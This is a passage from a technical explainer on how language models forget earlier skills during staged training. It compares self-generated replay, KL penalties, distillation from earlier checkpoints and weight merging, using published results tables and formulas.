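The last term keeps training the model on the kind of text it first learned from, and γ sets how strongly. It enters the objective directly, so group normalisation can't cancel it. But it has no reference score, so it pulls on the weights just as hard when no skill has declined. The probability the model assigns to general text is also only loosely related to any particular skill.

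If old data is unavailable, the model can generate its own. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) taught a model with 2 million parameters four operations on strings of digits, one after another, and replaying self-generated examples fully preserved the earlier operations. Cho and colleagues tried this with larger models in Task-Bank Self-Replay. A *task bank* is a list of old tasks with descriptions and a few examples. A frozen copy of the old model writes practice questions and answers for each task, and the trainer mixes these with the new material.

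The bank covered four well-known tests: general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday situations and yes-or-no reading questions. Four other tests stayed out of the bank and measured whether protection spread. Qwen3-4B then learned C-STANCE, a three-way classification task, with these results in percentage points:

| Training data | New-task gain | Average change on the four held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
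| New task only | +27.77 | −4.34 |
| With replay of one old task | +27.74 | −3.99 |
| With stored examples of four old tasks | +27.86 | +0.86 |
| With self-written examples of four old tasks | +27.85 | +1.07 |

Replay removed the average performance loss on tests it did not cover, without measurably reducing learning on the new task. This matters for regression penalties too, because a guard set is always incomplete. But the held-out tests resemble those in the bank. Both groups include arithmetic word problems and questions about everyday physical common sense, so the result shows only that replay protects related skills, not everything the model knows.

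Replay reduced new learning when it took the place of new examples. Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 new examples with replay examples the model had written itself. The largest drop on any held-out test shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 percentage points, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49. Each test had 512 questions and they used two random seeds, so both differences amount to only three to five questions per run.

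Models were less reliable at choosing what to replay. When only two of the four old tasks could be replayed, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 95.7% of its earlier correct answers if it chose the tasks knowing what the new one was, and 92.9% if they were chosen at random. Smaller models gained nothing from choosing. In a single trial, a 1.7-billion-parameter model added tasks it had made up to the replay bank, and its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems fell from 78% to 20%. The cause is unclear, because part of the drop came from answers without a readable final number and there was no matching run without the added tasks.

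*Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the training history to choose prompts. It favours those whose right answers gained the most probability when the model first learned the task. In the simplest case, the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability after learning to the probability before. A prompt that went from 10% to 80% scores 2.1, and one that went from 90% to 95% scores 0.05. The same rule might help to pick guard questions.

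Cho and colleagues used only supervised training, not reinforcement learning. Their results also suggest that a lower learning rate can reduce forgetting without any old data. At the lowest rate they tried, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 12.0 points on C-STANCE and kept 97.0% of its earlier correct answers. At a rate 30 times as high, it gained 9.7 points and kept 82.2%. Results between those rates were erratic, but any test of a regression penalty should still tune the learning rate first.

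### Why did many recipes drop the KL penalty?

The standard KL penalty, whose weight is often written β, covers only the prompts in training. It therefore needs no old tasks, only a copy of the old model. Lambert derives the policy that earns the most under this penalty. It gives each answer the probability

old probability × exp(reward / β)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old model solves a problem 10% of the time and a right answer earns 1. At β = 1, the best policy solves it only 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, it solves it more than 99.9% of the time. A strong KL penalty thus restricts new learning whether or not any old skill is at risk, while a weak one barely restrains the model.

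Many recipes for reasoning models and agents have dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, states that its developers removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty either. When his own group tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer's terminal, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final recipe.

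There was also less reason to keep the penalty. It had mainly stopped models from exploiting flaws in a learned reward, and a program that checks answers is harder to exploit. In most cases, the models that Chen and colleagues trained without the penalty also forgot little.

Developers still limit drift, but they measure it from a recent copy of the model instead of the old model. In long agent tasks, the copy that generates answers can differ from the copy that training updates. GLM-5's training ignores tokens whose probabilities in the two copies differ by more than a factor of two. This stabilises training but gives old skills no lasting protection, because the copy used as the reference changes along with the model.

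A KL term protects a behaviour better when it is applied to that behaviour directly. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a method for training agents, the model had to follow certain instructions that its training never rewarded. It gradually lost that ability, and in every run the score eventually fell to zero. Adding KL terms on those instructions prevented the collapse and allowed longer training. The extra training brought no significant improvement, so stopping early would have worked about as well.

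### How developers repair skills between stages

Companies usually train a model in stages, and a later stage can damage what an earlier one taught. *GLM-5* describes supervised training followed by separate stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. The reasoning stage trains on mathematics, science, code and tool use together rather than in sequence. After the last stage, the developers repair the accumulated damage by *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another.

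The saved final copies of earlier stages act as teachers. The current model answers prompts from those stages, and each token receives the advantage

log(teacher's probability / current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the current model gives it 20%, the advantage is about +1.1, and training makes the token more probable. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is about −1.1. This method compares the model with the teacher instead of comparing answers within a group, so one answer per prompt is enough.

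The distillation stage in *GLM-5* is the closest thing in the report to a regression penalty, since it scores the model against its own earlier versions on old prompts. But it measures distance from an earlier model rather than lost accuracy, and it runs after skills have already been lost. *GLM-5* describes right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning and a mixture of rules and learned judges for conversation, none of which penalises a lost skill. The account of the distillation stage gives no scores from before and after it, so readers can't tell how much it recovered.

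*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) describes similar methods at other developers. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a distillation stage in the middle of its reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use an earlier version of the model as one of its teachers. In one published case, training on internal documents lowered a Qwen3-8B model's score for following instructions from 85 to 79, and distillation from the earlier version brought it back to 83. Qiu mentions no developer that puts a regression penalty in the reward, though companies don't publish everything they do.

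### Replay during training or repair at the end?

Qiu compared replay and repair directly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and finally instruction following, each from a specialist model. In the replay versions, the model also practised prompts from earlier subjects, with its own previous version as the teacher. In the repair versions, it trained without replay and then learned from copies saved at every stage. The average covers 14 tests.

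| Protection | Extra training steps | Average (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.87 | 36.34 |
| Replay, same total in every stage | 28 | 46.66 | 36.29 |
| Replay, 3 steps per old subject and stage | 34 | 48.12 | 35.76 |
| Replay, 7 steps per old subject and stage | 70 | 48.95 | 35.10 |
| Repair at the end | 35 | 48.64 | 35.39 |
| Longer repair at the end | 70 | 48.35 | 34.71 |

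With enough replay, the two approaches scored about the same, and both nearly matched a model that learned all five subjects together (49.02%). Repeating the training changed the averages by up to 0.75 points, so the ranking of the top rows means little. Replay needs only one saved model, whereas repair needs a copy from every stage. In principle, replay from the previous version can't restore what that version had already forgotten, but this caused no visible harm over five stages.

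How the trainer divided replay among the old subjects also mattered. With a fixed total, each old subject got less practice as subjects accumulated, and safety got a single step. Giving every old subject three steps raised the average by 1.5 points with almost the same amount of replay. A penalty averaged over old tasks similarly gives each one less weight as tasks accumulate.

Protecting earlier subjects with the heaviest replay lowered the score on the newest subject, instruction following, by about one percentage point. The model had started at 22.69%, so this was roughly 9% of the gain it would otherwise have made.

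Merging the weight changes of the five specialists beat all of these methods without any training, scoring 52.29%. However, it needs every specialist at once. The specialists also all came from the same starting model and had changed very little from it, which favours merging. When Qiu merged them one at a time, the average was still 50.42%, but the model gave safe answers to only 19.6% of the prompts in one test of harmful requests.

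### The comparisons that are missing

Qiu describes a study of continual reinforcement learning in which replaying old prompts with fresh answers worked better than a KL penalty on the same prompts. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, so a stronger one might have done better.

No comparable test includes a regression penalty. SCoL compares its penalty with training without one, but not with replay or a hard limit, and the replay experiments have no version that penalises lost accuracy. A fair test would give every method the same model, the same old questions and the same computing time, and measure retention on old tasks that none of the methods had used.

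There is good reason to expect replay to work better than a guard set where both are possible, because training on an old question shows how to change each weight. When the same question is in a guard set, it contributes only part of a single score, which can show that an update did harm but not how to avoid it.

The penalty has two advantages that such a test should look for. It can guide choices that have no gradient, such as which text a model should write for its own training. It also keeps the old questions out of the training data, so they remain a fair test of whether the skill survived. A trainer could replay some old questions and hold others back for a penalty or a gate, but there seems to be no published experiment on that combination either.
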